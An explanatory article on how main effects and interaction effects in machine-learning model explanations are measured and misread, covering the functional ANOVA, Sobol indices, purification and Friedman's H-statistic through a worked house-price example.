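# Main Effects and Interaction Effects in Model Explanations: How They Are Measured and Why People Misread Them

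## Main effects and interactions in a model's prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes in features, which are input variables such as a house's size or a patient's age, and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability of disease. People who ask why a model made a prediction usually get a list of features with a number beside each one. Some of the prediction comes from single features, and these parts are called main effects. Another part, called an interaction effect, comes only from two or more features in combination. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the phrase "not good" as a simple example. A model that rates the mood of film reviews cannot rate this phrase correctly by scoring "not" and "good" separately and adding the scores.

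The vocabulary is much older than machine learning. Tsang and colleagues trace the idea to the agricultural trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in the 1840s, which used factorial designs, experiments that include every combination of the treatments. In the 1920s, when many researchers thought it better to investigate one question at a time, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only factorial experiments yield any information about interactions. The functional ANOVA, a general way of splitting a function into main effects and interactions, takes its name from his analysis of variance.

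Fisher decomposed the results of experiments. Someone explaining a model decomposes a function, which they can evaluate at any input, including inputs nobody has observed. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the result describes the model, and it describes the world only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### A table of house prices

A small example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* is enough to show most of the difficulties. A model predicts the price of a house from two features, its location (good or bad) and its size (big or small). There are four possible inputs and so four predictions, here in thousands:

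| | Small | Big | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| Good location | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Gain from location | 50 | 150 | |

The model adds 100 for size in a bad location and 200 in a good one, so no single number describes the effect of size. The difference between these two gains measures the interaction, and it can be computed from the four predictions: 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 100. This is called the second difference because it is a difference between two differences. The gains from location are 50 and 150, which also differ by 100. The interaction therefore belongs to the pair of features, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is responsible for it.

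Molnar compares this table with another in which the big house in a good location costs 300. There, size always adds 100, location always adds 50, and the second difference is zero. Such a model is additive, meaning its output is the sum of a function of location and a function of size. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) gives the general definition that two features interact if the change in output from changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, the whole function is a sum of two parts, each of which leaves out one of the two features. A product of two features is the most familiar kind of interaction, but the definition also covers others. The sine of x + z, for example, contains an interaction because it cannot be written as a function of x plus a function of z.

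Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, trained models to predict medical insurance charges on four fifths of a dataset of 1,338 records. Smoking had a large effect on its own. It also had an interaction effect, which changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

### Two ways to split the same 400

To say how much of the model's prediction of 400 for the big house in a good location comes from size, we first have to define "without size", because the model cannot run on an incomplete input. Explanation methods replace the features whose influence is being removed with values from a reference. The reference can be a single input or a collection of inputs, called a reference distribution or background distribution. Merrick and Taly (2019) note in *The Explanation Game* that in practice the starting point is typically either the model's average output or its output for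 a baseline input, such as an empty string for a text classifier.

If the small house in a bad location is the reference, the starting prediction is 150. Improving only the location adds 50, and enlarging only the house adds 100, which brings the total to 300. The model predicts 400 for the large house in a good location, so the remaining 100 is interaction. Molnar splits the prediction the same way.

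The reference can also be the average prediction over a dataset with one house of each kind, which is 250. To find the effect of size, we make every house in the dataset big, leave the locations as they are, and average the predictions. This gives (400 + 250) / 2 = 325, which is 75 above the overall average. The average prediction with some features fixed and the others varying as in the data is called the model's partial dependence on the fixed features. The same procedure for a good location gives (400 + 200) / 2 = 300, which is 50 above the overall average. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 375, so the interaction is the remaining 25 in the prediction of 400 for a big house in a good location.

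| House | Prediction | Reference: bad/small | Reference: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good/big | 400 | 150 + 50 + 100 + 100 | 250 + 50 + 75 + 25 |
| Good/small | 200 | 150 + 50 + 0 + 0 | 250 + 50 − 75 − 25 |
| Bad/big | 250 | 150 + 0 + 100 + 0 | 250 − 50 + 75 − 25 |
| Bad/small | 150 | 150 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 250 − 50 − 75 + 25 |

*(In each sum the order is starting point, location, size, interaction.)*

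Every row adds up in both columns, but the effects depend on the reference. For the good/big house, the main effect of size is 100 and the interaction is 100 when the reference is the bad/small house. When the reference is the average, they are 75 and 25. The main effect of location is 50 in both columns by coincidence. With the bad/small house as reference, it is what a good location adds to a small house, and with the average as reference, it is half of 100, the average gain from location.

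A little algebra shows what stays fixed. Let G be 1 for a good location and 0 for a bad one, and let B be 1 for a big house and 0 for a small one. The table is then

150 + 50G + 100B + 100GB,

and it is equally

250 + 100(G − ½) + 150(B − ½) + 100(G − ½)(B − ½).

The coefficient of the product, which equals the second difference, is 100 in both cases, and only the reference point changes. Oh shows that for a product of two features with coefficient c, the interaction part of a prediction, averaged over the reference data, is c times the first feature's distance from its mean times the second feature's distance from its mean. This gives 100 × 1 × 1 = 100 when the reference is the bad/small house and 100 × ½ × ½ = 25 when it is the average. For the same model in a town where only one house in ten has a good location, and half the houses in either kind of location are big, the interaction part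 becomes 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45, and the full split is 210 + 90 + 55 + 45.

The sign of the interaction also depends on the reference. With the average as reference, the model's positive product term gives the small house in a good location an interaction of −25, which a reader might take to mean that the two features work against each other in the model. The same term gives the small house in a bad location an interaction of +25, even though both features are drawbacks, because together they lower the prediction by less than the sum of their average penalties.

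Statisticians call the two splits reference coding and effect coding. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that effects can move between the main terms and the interaction term without changing any prediction, and that in an extreme case the main effects disappear altogether. For the house table, the expression 100 + 100(G + 1)(B + ½) gives all four prices correctly with no separate term for location or size. Nobody would choose it, since its zero point corresponds to no possible house, but the four predictions do not rule it out. Lengerich and colleagues argue for adopting the functional ANOVA as a convention, which leaves to the interaction only the variation that single features cannot account for. If the four kinds of house are equally common, that convention gives the column with the average as reference.

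So a report that "the main effect of size is 75" is incomplete unless it names the reference. The choice between the two references depends on the question. An owner who wants to know how an extension would change the price of a small house on a poor street has reason to use that house as the reference. The average is a reasonable reference for a buyer who wants to know why one house costs more than most.

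### Local explanations, global explanations and lists of single numbers

The splits above are local explanations because each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a dataset. Molnar's *Methods Overview* classes partial dependence as global. Partial dependence is an average, so it can hide differences between houses. In the house table, the partial dependence on size is 175 for small and 325 for big, a gain of 150. No house has that gain, because the gain is 100 in a bad location and 200 in a good one.

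Averaging can hide a feature's effect completely. In *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, Molnar describes a feature that raises the prediction for half of the data and lowers it for the other half. The average can then be a flat line, and a reader would conclude that the feature does nothing. He also points out that partial dependence has a causal interpretation for the model, because one changes a feature and observes the output, but not necessarily for the real world.

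Local explanations have their own format that hides interactions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used the name "additive feature attribution methods" for methods that assign each feature one number, such that the numbers sum to the prediction minus a baseline. For the big house in a good location, the prediction is 400 and the baseline is the average, 250, so the two numbers must sum to 150. The main effects are 50 and 75, and the remaining 25 comes from the interaction. The list has no entry for interactions, so the designer of the method has to assign the 25 to location, to size, or partly to each. The reader then cannot recover the interaction from the list.

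Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features meets a few plausible requirements. Their proof assumes that someone has already defined, for every group of features, the model's output when only those features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, stresses that the proof leaves this choice open and that the choice matters. This is the same problem as choosing a reference, and theorems about fair division don't solve it.

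### Correlation, curves and the world outside the model

Interaction in a model is easy to confuse with correlation between features. Correlation is a fact about which houses exist. If nearly all big houses stand in good locations, size and location are correlated, but the four predictions are what they were and the second difference is still 100. Change the 400 to 300 and the interaction is gone while the correlation remains. (Correlation does alter the average from which one counts, and so it can alter the split.)

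König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, distinguish interaction from dependence between features with an example that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but together give the exact location, so they interact. Proximity to the ocean is useful alone, but the coordinates can replace it because the exact location determines the distance to the ocean. People confuse the two relations because both affect how well features predict in combination. Interaction raises the features' joint predictive power above the sum of their individual contributions, while shared information lowers it. König and colleagues construct a case in which these effects cancel exactly, so that each of two features explains half of the variation in the outcome and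 both together explain all of it. Two independent features whose effects simply add give the same figures, so importance scores built on such figures are the same in both cases.

A feature can have a curved effect without interacting with another feature. *Non-linear models*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, describes house prices that rise rapidly with floor area among small homes and more slowly above about 2,500 square feet. The value of additional floor area therefore depends on how big the house already is. As long as the curve has the same shape in every location, size and location do not interact.

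In data, though, curves and interactions can be very hard to tell apart when features are correlated. Matuschek and Kliegl (2015), in *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects*, simulated 5,000 responses that depended only on the square of a variable x, plus noise. They then added a variable z, which had a correlation of about 0.70 with x and no influence on the response, and fitted a model with straight-line effects of x and z and a product term. The product term was strongly significant, with a t-value of 15 (they count anything above 2 as significant). When x is far from zero, z usually has the same sign, so the product of x and z tends to be large where the square of x is large. The model had no term for the curve, so the product term approximated it.

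The same thing can happen with real data. Matuschek and Kliegl reanalysed survey data on how many years of schooling 7,748 children expected to complete. When they modelled the effects of the mother's and father's education as straight lines, the interaction between the two was positive, so two educated parents seemed to count for more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction turned negative when they added squared terms, and vanished when they used a fully flexible curve for each parent. Researchers could have built a substantive theory of family influence on any of the three results, and statistical grounds alone are not enough to choose between them.

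Interactions in a model can differ from interactions in the world. Suppose that real prices follow the house table exactly, but the analyst fits a model that can only add effects. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 375 for good/big, 225 for good/small, 275 for bad/big and 125 for bad/small. Every prediction is wrong by 25, and the second difference is zero. An explanation that reports no interaction is then correct about the model, even though real house prices do have one.

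Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can also contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship, particularly when some features are strongly correlated. Oh found small ones even with independent features. He fitted three kinds of model to noisy samples from a purely additive function. His measure of pairwise interaction is exactly zero for any function without a term that joins the two features, but the largest score for any pair ranged from about 2 percent of the standard deviation of the output, in a neural network, to about 7 percent, in a random forest (an average of many decision trees). The models must therefore have acquired these interactions in training. An analyst who ignored every score below 10 percent would have lost nothing here.

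### Pairs and larger groups

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. The interaction between location and size is pairwise, or of order two, and an interaction among three or more features is higher-order. For example, a model might add 80 to the price if a house is big, stands in a good location and has a garden, and add nothing otherwise. The second difference for size and location is then zero among houses without a garden and 80 among houses with one. The difference between these two second differences, also 80, measures the three-way interaction, just as the difference between two gains measured the pairwise one.

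Tsang and colleagues give the general test. A group of features interacts if one cannot write the function as a sum of parts that each leave out a different member of the group. The garden rule meets this test because its bonus depends on all three conditions at once, and no sum of functions of two features each can produce such a bonus. Under this definition, when a group of features interacts, the smaller groups within it also interact. Size and location, for example, interact under the garden rule because the value of size depends on the location when there is a garden.

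Whether the pair also gets its own number again depends on the reference. If we count from a house that meets none of the conditions, the whole 80 goes to the group of three, and every single feature and every pair gets zero. If we count from the average over eight equally common kinds of house, the 80 splits into eight parts of 10: the starting point, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. A garden then has a main effect of 10, although under the rule a garden alone adds nothing. The number of groups also grows fast as features are added. Ten features form 1,023 groups, counting single features, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. This is why Tsang and colleagues call it intractable to test every combination separately as the order rises.

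## Splitting a whole model into pure effects: the functional ANOVA

The functional ANOVA takes the average as its reference and splits a model's prediction for every possible input at once. The result is a set of functions: a curve for each feature, a surface for each pair, and so on up to one function of all the features together. For a model with three features, the split is

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃).

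The first term is a constant. The terms with one feature are the main effects, those with two are the pairwise interactions, and the last is the three-way interaction. In general there is one term for every group of features, including the empty group, so a model with p features has 2^p terms.

### Averaging and subtracting

Suppose that the features are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. (Correlated features need a different construction.) The constant f₀ is then the model's average output. To find the main effect of x₁, one holds x₁ at some value, averages the output over all the other features, and subtracts f₀. For a pair, one holds both features, averages over the rest, and subtracts what the smaller terms already account for:

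f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = (average output with x₁ and x₂ fixed) − f₀ − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂).

The three-way term is what remains. In *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, Owen (2012) defines the effect of a group of any size by subtracting the effects of all smaller groups within it from the function, then averaging the result over the features outside the group. A main effect is therefore the partial dependence curve, shifted so that its average is zero. An interaction is a pure effect because it contains only what the group adds beyond its subgroups.

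If the four kinds of house in the house table are equally common, this gives the split with the average as reference. The constant is 250, and the effects are ±50 for location, ±75 for size and ±25 for the interaction.

The same arithmetic works with more than two categories. *Sobol’ indices* (2016), a set of lecture slides, applies it to potato yields for three fertilizers and four varieties. The overall mean is 123. Adding the effects of the third fertilizer (+19.4), the first variety (−1.1) and their interaction (+10.5) gives the observed yield of 151.8.

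*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) defines the split by a single condition: every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own features, whatever values its other features have. In the house table, the interaction terms average to zero along each row and each column. The potato interactions do the same along all three rows and all four columns.

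Only one split satisfies this condition. If we average both sides of such a split over every feature except x₁, each term that involves another feature becomes zero, leaving only f₀ + f₁(x₁). So f₁ must be the average output with x₁ fixed, minus the constant f₀. The same argument with two features fixed determines the pairwise terms, and so on for larger groups of features. The formula 100 + 100(G + 1)(B + ½), which also reproduces all four house prices, fails the condition because its product term does not average to zero.

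The same condition makes the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model's output. The output variance is the average of the squared sum of all the non-constant terms, which expands into squares and cross-products. The cross-product of f₁ and f₁₂ averages to zero because only f₁₂ involves x₂, and f₁₂ averages to zero over x₂. The same holds for any two different terms, since at least one of them involves a feature that the other lacks. Only the squares remain, and their averages are the variances of the terms. This argument requires the features to be independent, because the weights used in averaging over x₂ must be the same for every value of x₁.

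### Shares of the variance

The location effect in the house table is always 50 above or below zero, so its variance is 50² = 2,500. Size has a variance of 75² = 5,625 and the interaction 25² = 625. The sum is 8,750, which is also what one gets by computing the variance of the four predictions directly. Size therefore has 64.3 percent of the variance, location 28.6 percent and the interaction 7.1 percent. (For the potatoes, the interaction's share is about 20 percent.)

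Sobol′ calls these shares global sensitivity indices, and most other people call them Sobol indices. A feature's first-order index counts only its main effect, while its total index counts every term that includes the feature. For location, these are 28.6 and 35.7 percent, and the difference is the interaction's share. An analyst who ranks features by the first-order index alone can miss important ones. Sobol′ imagines a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each amount might have a tiny main effect while the pair has a large joint effect, which would indicate that compounds of the two elements matter.

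He thought the indices were fairly obvious and the real advance was a way to estimate them without computing any of the terms. To find the total index of location, we draw a house at random and record its predicted price, then redraw its location, keep its size the same, and record the price again. Half the average squared difference between the two prices equals the variance of all terms that involve location. In the house table, half of the redraws leave the location unchanged, and the others move the price by 50 or 150. The average squared difference is 6,250, and half of that is 3,125, the sum of 2,500 for location and 625 for the interaction.

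The decomposition is older than the indices. Owen traces it to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who split the variance in tables with a finite number of categories, and credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending it to functions of continuous variables in 1948. Hoeffding's *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* is about U-statistics, estimates that average a function over all groups of a given number of observations. Sobol′ reached the same decomposition in 1969 by writing a function as a sum of many simple standard functions and grouping those that involve the same variables. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol′, 1990) presented the theorem and the sampling algorithm together.

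In 2004 Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to black-box functions, such as fitted machine-learning models, to measure how much is lost by leaving interactions out. For any group of features, his measure adds up the variances of all terms that contain the whole group. Under the garden rule (a bonus of 80 only for a big house in a good location with a garden), each of the seven non-constant terms is either +10 or −10 when the eight kinds of house are equally common, so each has a variance of 100. Hooker's measure for location and size is 200 out of a total of 700, because it counts the pair's own term and the three-way term. If the measure is close to zero for a pair, an analyst can drop every interaction that contains the pair, and the remaining terms may be simple enough to plot.

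### The same model in a town with few good locations

In the town from the earlier example, only one house in ten has a good location, and half the houses in each kind of location are big. The model stays the same, but most of the figures that describe it change.

| | Half in good locations | One in ten in good locations |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 250 | 210 |
| Average gain from size | 150 | 110 |
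| Average gain from location | 100 | 100 |
| Variance from location | 2,500 (28.6%) | 900 (21.7%) |
| Variance from size | 5,625 (64.3%) | 3,025 (72.9%) |
| Variance from the interaction | 625 (7.1%) | 225 (5.4%) |
| Total variance | 8,750 | 4,150 |

The average gain from size is now 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, because fewer houses get the larger gain. The main effect of size therefore depends on both the model and the town. Someone who reads 150 in a report from one town and 110 in a report from the other might wrongly conclude that the towns use different models, or that the second model gives less weight to size.

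*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for a model with two straight-line effects and a product term. When the features are independent, the slope of one feature's main effect is its own coefficient plus the product's coefficient times the average of the other feature. For size, this is 100 + 100 × 0.5 = 150 in the first town and 100 + 100 × 0.1 = 110 in the second. Without a product term, the slope would be the same everywhere. So if the slope changes when an analyst applies the same model to another population with independent features, the model must contain an interaction.

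The variance shares also depend on the population, and a feature's share can rise even as its effect shrinks. The gain from size is smaller in the second town, but size has a larger share of the variance because nine in ten houses there have a bad location, so location varies less. An interaction with a small share of the variance can also have a large effect on a few houses. For a big house in a good location in the second town, the interaction accounts for 45 of the 190 by which its price exceeds the average, nearly a quarter. The interaction's share of the total variance is only 5.4 percent because just one house in twenty is both big and in a good location.

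### Main effects inside the pairwise terms

Some models are already built from separate terms. A generalized additive model is a sum of one curve per feature, which makes it easy to plot. Such models are less accurate than models that permit interactions, so Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding terms for selected pairs of features. One can still plot every term, with each pair shown as a coloured map.

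But the plotted terms may not be the pure effects. Effects can move between terms without changing any prediction, so training for accuracy alone does not determine which term contains them. If the pairwise term for location and size contains all four house prices, both main-effect curves are flat, and a reader would conclude that neither feature matters by itself. The risk is greatest in models made of small decision trees that each split on two features, because nothing in their training favours main effects over interactions.

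Lengerich and colleagues correct this after training, using an algorithm they call purification. It finds a row or column of a pairwise table whose average isn't zero, subtracts that average from every cell in the row or column, and adds it to the corresponding feature's main effect. The table below starts with all four prices in the pairwise term and gives every house equal weight.

| Step | Pairwise term (bad/small, bad/big, good/small, good/big) | Location (bad, good) | Size (small, big) | Constant |
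|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150, 250, 200, 400 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move the average for each location | −50, +50, −100, +100 | 200, 300 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Move the average for each size | +25, −25, −25, +25 | 200, 300 | −75, +75 | 0 |
| Move the average of the location effect | +25, −25, −25, +25 | −50, +50 | −75, +75 | 250 |

The terms for each house add up to the same price at every step. For example, the big house in a good location ends with 25 + 50 + 75 + 250 = 400. If a model has larger groups, the algorithm starts with the largest and works down, so the averages of a three-way term go into the pairwise terms first and may then move to the main effects and the constant.

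One pass is enough when the weights are equal. With other weights, centring the columns can move the row means away from zero again, so the algorithm has to repeat the pass. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In their simulations, the first pass made almost all of the adjustment.

They tried the method on models that predict hospital deaths in MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care patients. One model was trained by fitting the main effects first and the pairwise terms only to what was left over, so one would expect the pairwise terms to contain little of the main effects. As expected, purification made no visible difference to the curve for age. But it markedly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that reflects kidney function. This feature takes part in many interactions, and the pairwise terms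 had kept some of its main effect despite the training procedure. A doctor who looked only at the original curve would have misjudged how the predicted risk changes on average with the test result, even though purification didn't change the model's prediction for any patient.

The purified curve also depended on the weights, as in the example of the two towns. Lengerich and colleagues compared equal weights for all combinations of values, weights equal to the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. The curves for blood urea nitrogen differed, for example near a value of 50. The researchers argue that the true distribution of patients is the right choice, but an analyst can only estimate it.

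Purification can change a conclusion. In a model of Californian house prices, the original term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. The purified term removed this error, which came from the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Lengerich and colleagues also reconsidered a simulation study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which had suggested that random forests are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. Wright and colleagues had labelled one simulated dataset "interaction only" because the outcome was the product of two variants. After purification, that dataset has two main effects with coefficients of 0.5 and an interaction of 0.25. The "synergistic" dataset has the same interaction, but its main effects are three times as large. The study had therefore varied the main effects while keeping the interaction constant.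 Lengerich and colleagues interpreted its results more favourably, as evidence that forests find an interaction more readily when its features also have strong main effects.

A purified curve excludes interactions, but other methods that draw one curve per feature may include them. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) studied four such methods, including partial dependence and a global version of Shapley values, and found that they treat the non-additive part of a model differently. Two methods can therefore give different curves for the same feature, even if each curve is correct by its method's definition.

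### Whether a split with 2^p terms explains anything

The decomposition of a model with 20 features has 1,048,576 terms, and plots of them all would be no easier to understand than the model. Fumagalli and colleagues call the full set of pure contributions difficult to interpret for this reason. People usually reply that most of the terms are negligible. Sobol′ credits H. Rabitz with the suggestion that low-order interactions often have the main impact on a model's output, and shows how to check it. If we drop all terms above some order, the average squared error, as a share of the total variance, equals the sum of the dropped terms' shares. For the house table, dropping the interaction gives an error of 7.1 percent of the total variance.

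One of Sobol′'s examples is a product of eight factors, each depending on one feature, so every group of features interacts. Two of the factors vary a lot and six vary little. The decomposition has 255 non-constant terms, but by his figures the eight main effects account for about 78 percent of the variance and the 28 pairwise terms for about 20 percent. No three-way term accounts for more than 0.2 percent.

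Fitted models give similar results. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model on six datasets with between 8 and 81 features, then split the predictions using a method that allows for correlated features. Main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced between 85 and 99 percent of the variance in the predictions of the boosted trees and neural networks. On the 81-feature superconductor dataset, main effects alone reproduced 86 and 89 percent. Some of the missing variance comes from estimation error rather than higher-order interactions. For a network built without any interactions, the method recovered only 94 percent of the variance in predicted California house prices.

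*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reports a less favourable case in which main effects reproduced 54 percent of the variation and a larger approximation reproduced 77 percent. It also notes that the split is no longer unique when many combinations of categories never occur in the data. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) plot interactions on the assumption that effects involving more than two inputs don't matter. They consider this often adequate, but sensibly add a check of fit to flag models for which it isn't.

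Images are a harder test because they have so many features. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, examined a neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.5 percent accuracy from 784 pixels, which form more than 10^236 groups. They estimated the mean dimension, the average order of the terms weighted by their shares of the variance, which can be computed by adding up the total indices of all the features. It is 1 for an additive model and 1.07 for the house table. For the network's ten scores, one for each digit, it was between 1.35 and 1.92. Interactions among very many pixels are therefore negligible. Still, a mean dimension of 1.92 is compatible with up to 46 percent of the variance being in terms of order three or more, so pairs may not suffice.

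The result also depends on which output one explains. The network's last step turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Exponentiating turns sums into products, which can contain high-order interactions. When Hoyt and Owen drew each pixel from images of a single digit, the mean dimension of the probabilities ranged from about 3 to 36. In both cases they drew the pixels independently, so the images look more like noise than handwriting. They acknowledge that real images occupy only a tiny part of the space they sampled.

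The reply is right about variance, but a model's variance can be mostly low-order even when its logic is not. In the garden rule, main effects and pairs account for six sevenths of the variance (about 86 percent), even though the rule is a single condition on three features. Schmid (2026), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, notes that the field concentrates on main effects and pairs, which line plots and heatmaps can display. An analyst who used only those effects would give a bonus of 70 to a house that meets all three conditions. They would also add 10 to the price of a house that meets none and subtract 10 from one that meets exactly one, although the rule changes neither price.

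## Friedman's H-statistic

The functional ANOVA splits a whole model into terms, but an analyst often wants one number for how strongly two particular features interact. Friedman and Popescu proposed such a number, the H-statistic, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. The models in their paper add up many simple rules, such as one that raises the prediction for houses with many rooms in areas with little pollution. A model may contain many rules that involve both features and still have hardly any interaction between them, because rules can cancel each other out. Friedman and Popescu therefore calculated the H-statistic from the model's output, so it applies to any model that one can evaluate at chosen inputs.

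### Two features

Let F₁ and F₂ be the model's partial dependence on each of two features, and F₁₂ its partial dependence on both together, all shifted so that they average zero over the data. If the features do not interact, F₁₂ equals F₁ + F₂ everywhere. The pairwise statistic measures how far the model departs from this:

H₁₂² = Σ (F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / Σ F₁₂²

Both sums run over the rows of the data. The ratio is the share of the joint effect's variation that the two separate effects leave unexplained. For the house table, with one house of each kind, the numbers are:

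| House | Joint effect F₁₂ | Location F₁ | Size F₂ | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/big | +150 | +50 | +75 | +25 |
| Good/small | −50 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| Bad/big | 0 | −50 | +75 | −25 |
| Bad/small | −100 | −50 | −75 | +25 |
| Sum of squares | 35,000 | | | 2,500 |

H² is 2,500 / 35,000 = 0.071, so H is about 0.27. H² equals the interaction's 7.1 percent share of the variance in the functional ANOVA because the model has only these two features and they are independent.

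A value of 0 means that the features do not interact. A value of 1 usually means that F₁ and F₂ are both flat and the whole joint effect is interaction, as *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, explains. In one sentence of *Feature Interaction*, Molnar wrongly writes that the statistic is 1 when the sum of the separate functions explains all of the variance. His own formula gives 0 in that case, and his next sentence describes a value of 1 correctly. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, makes the same mistake.

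The main effects cancel out of the numerator but remain in the denominator, as the algebra in *REPID* (2022) shows. So H can change when the interaction does not. Suppose every big house costs 200 more than before, whatever its location. The second difference is still 100 and the leftover column stays the same, but the sum of squares for the joint effect rises to 135,000. The squared statistic falls to 0.019 and H to 0.14, about half its former value.

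### One feature, three features and the whole model

To find out whether a feature interacts with anything at all, Friedman and Popescu compare the full model F, also centred at zero, with the sum of two parts. One is the partial dependence on that feature, and the other, F₋₁, is the partial dependence on all the other features together:

H₁² = Σ (F − F₁ − F₋₁)² / Σ F²

For three features, they subtract everything that single features and pairs can account for:

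H₁₂₃² = Σ (F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃)² / Σ F₁₂₃²

The single-feature functions return with a plus sign because each of them is contained in two of the pair functions, so subtracting the pairs removes it twice. hstats, a package for the programming language R, adds a global version, which measures what all p main effects together leave unexplained:

H² = Σ (F − F₁ − F₂ − … − Fₚ)² / Σ F²

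The house table has only one interaction, so the pairwise, one-against-all and global versions all give 0.071. They give different values for the garden rule, whose bonus depends on three features at once. Each of the rule's seven non-constant terms again has a variance of 100, which gives the following values.

| Version | Squared value | H |
|---|---|---|
| Location and size | 100 / 300 = 0.333 | 0.58 |
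| Location against all other features | 300 / 700 = 0.429 | 0.65 |
| Location, size and garden | 100 / 700 = 0.143 | 0.38 |
| Global | 400 / 700 = 0.571 | 0.76 |

The pairwise denominator is only 300 because averaging over gardens removes every term that involves the garden. The differing denominators make the values hard to compare, since the pair scores 0.333 and the group of three scores 0.143 even though both interactions have the same variance. For independent features, the squared one-against-all statistic is the feature's total Sobol index minus its first-order index, here 400/700 − 100/700.

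Friedman and Popescu use the versions in sequence to avoid testing every group. They simulated 5,000 rows with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. The first three features interacted as a group, the fourth and fifth interacted as a pair, and the next three had purely additive effects. The one-against-all statistic identified the first five features. The pairwise statistic then linked the first feature to the second and third, and the fourth to the fifth. The three-way statistic showed that the first three features interact as a group, not just in pairs. These results all matched the simulated interactions, but Friedman and Popescu point out that real data seldom divide so cleanly into strong interactions and none.

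### H and its square

Friedman and Popescu define the statistic as a square but plot its square root. By default, hstats prints the square, with an option to plot the root, while other programs report the root. Only the square is a share of variation. For the house table, the root is 0.27, so interaction accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the joint effect. A reader who takes 0.27 as the share overestimates it almost fourfold.

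The two scales differ most for small values. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) reports a squared value of 0.14 for an interaction built into simulated data, which would be 0.38 as H. An analyst who discards values below 0.1 would drop the house-price interaction on the squared scale but keep it on the unsquared one. A report should therefore state whether it gives H or H², and which version of the statistic it uses.

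### A negligible effect with a perfect score

Suppose the house-price model has one more term, 0.001·x₁·x₂. Here x₁ is 1 if the house number is even and −1 if it is odd, and x₂ is 1 if the front door is blue and −1 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common and unrelated to location and size. Prices are in thousands, so the term raises or lowers the price of a house by one unit of currency. The house number has no effect when averaged over door colours, and neither does the door colour when averaged over house numbers. F₁ and F₂ are therefore zero, the joint effect consists entirely of interaction, and H is exactly 1. A ranking by H would place this pair far above location and size, whose H is 0.27.

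The problem arises in practice because fitted models pick up slight effects from irrelevant features. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees to a standard simulated dataset with ten features. The outcome depends on five of them, and only the first two interact. The H-statistic from the R package gbm gave the highest scores to two pairs of irrelevant features and missed the true interaction. The measure they proposed instead, based on how much one feature's importance varies as the other is held at different values, ranked the true pair first.

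Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, used the same equation to simulate 1,000 rows and fitted a random forest. This time H did detect the true interaction, but it also showed numerous strong interactions among the irrelevant features. Their joint effects were close to zero, so small fluctuations in the numerator were enough to produce a large ratio. Inglis and colleagues' remedy is to leave out the denominator and take the root of the average squared leftover:

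√( Σ (F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / n )

where n is the number of rows. This unnormalised version is in the units of the prediction. It gives 25 for location and size, in thousands, and 0.001 for the house number and the door. In the simulation, most of the spurious interactions disappeared. (Molnar's textbook prints the formula without the division by n. That would give 50 for the four houses and 500 for four hundred houses in the same proportions.)

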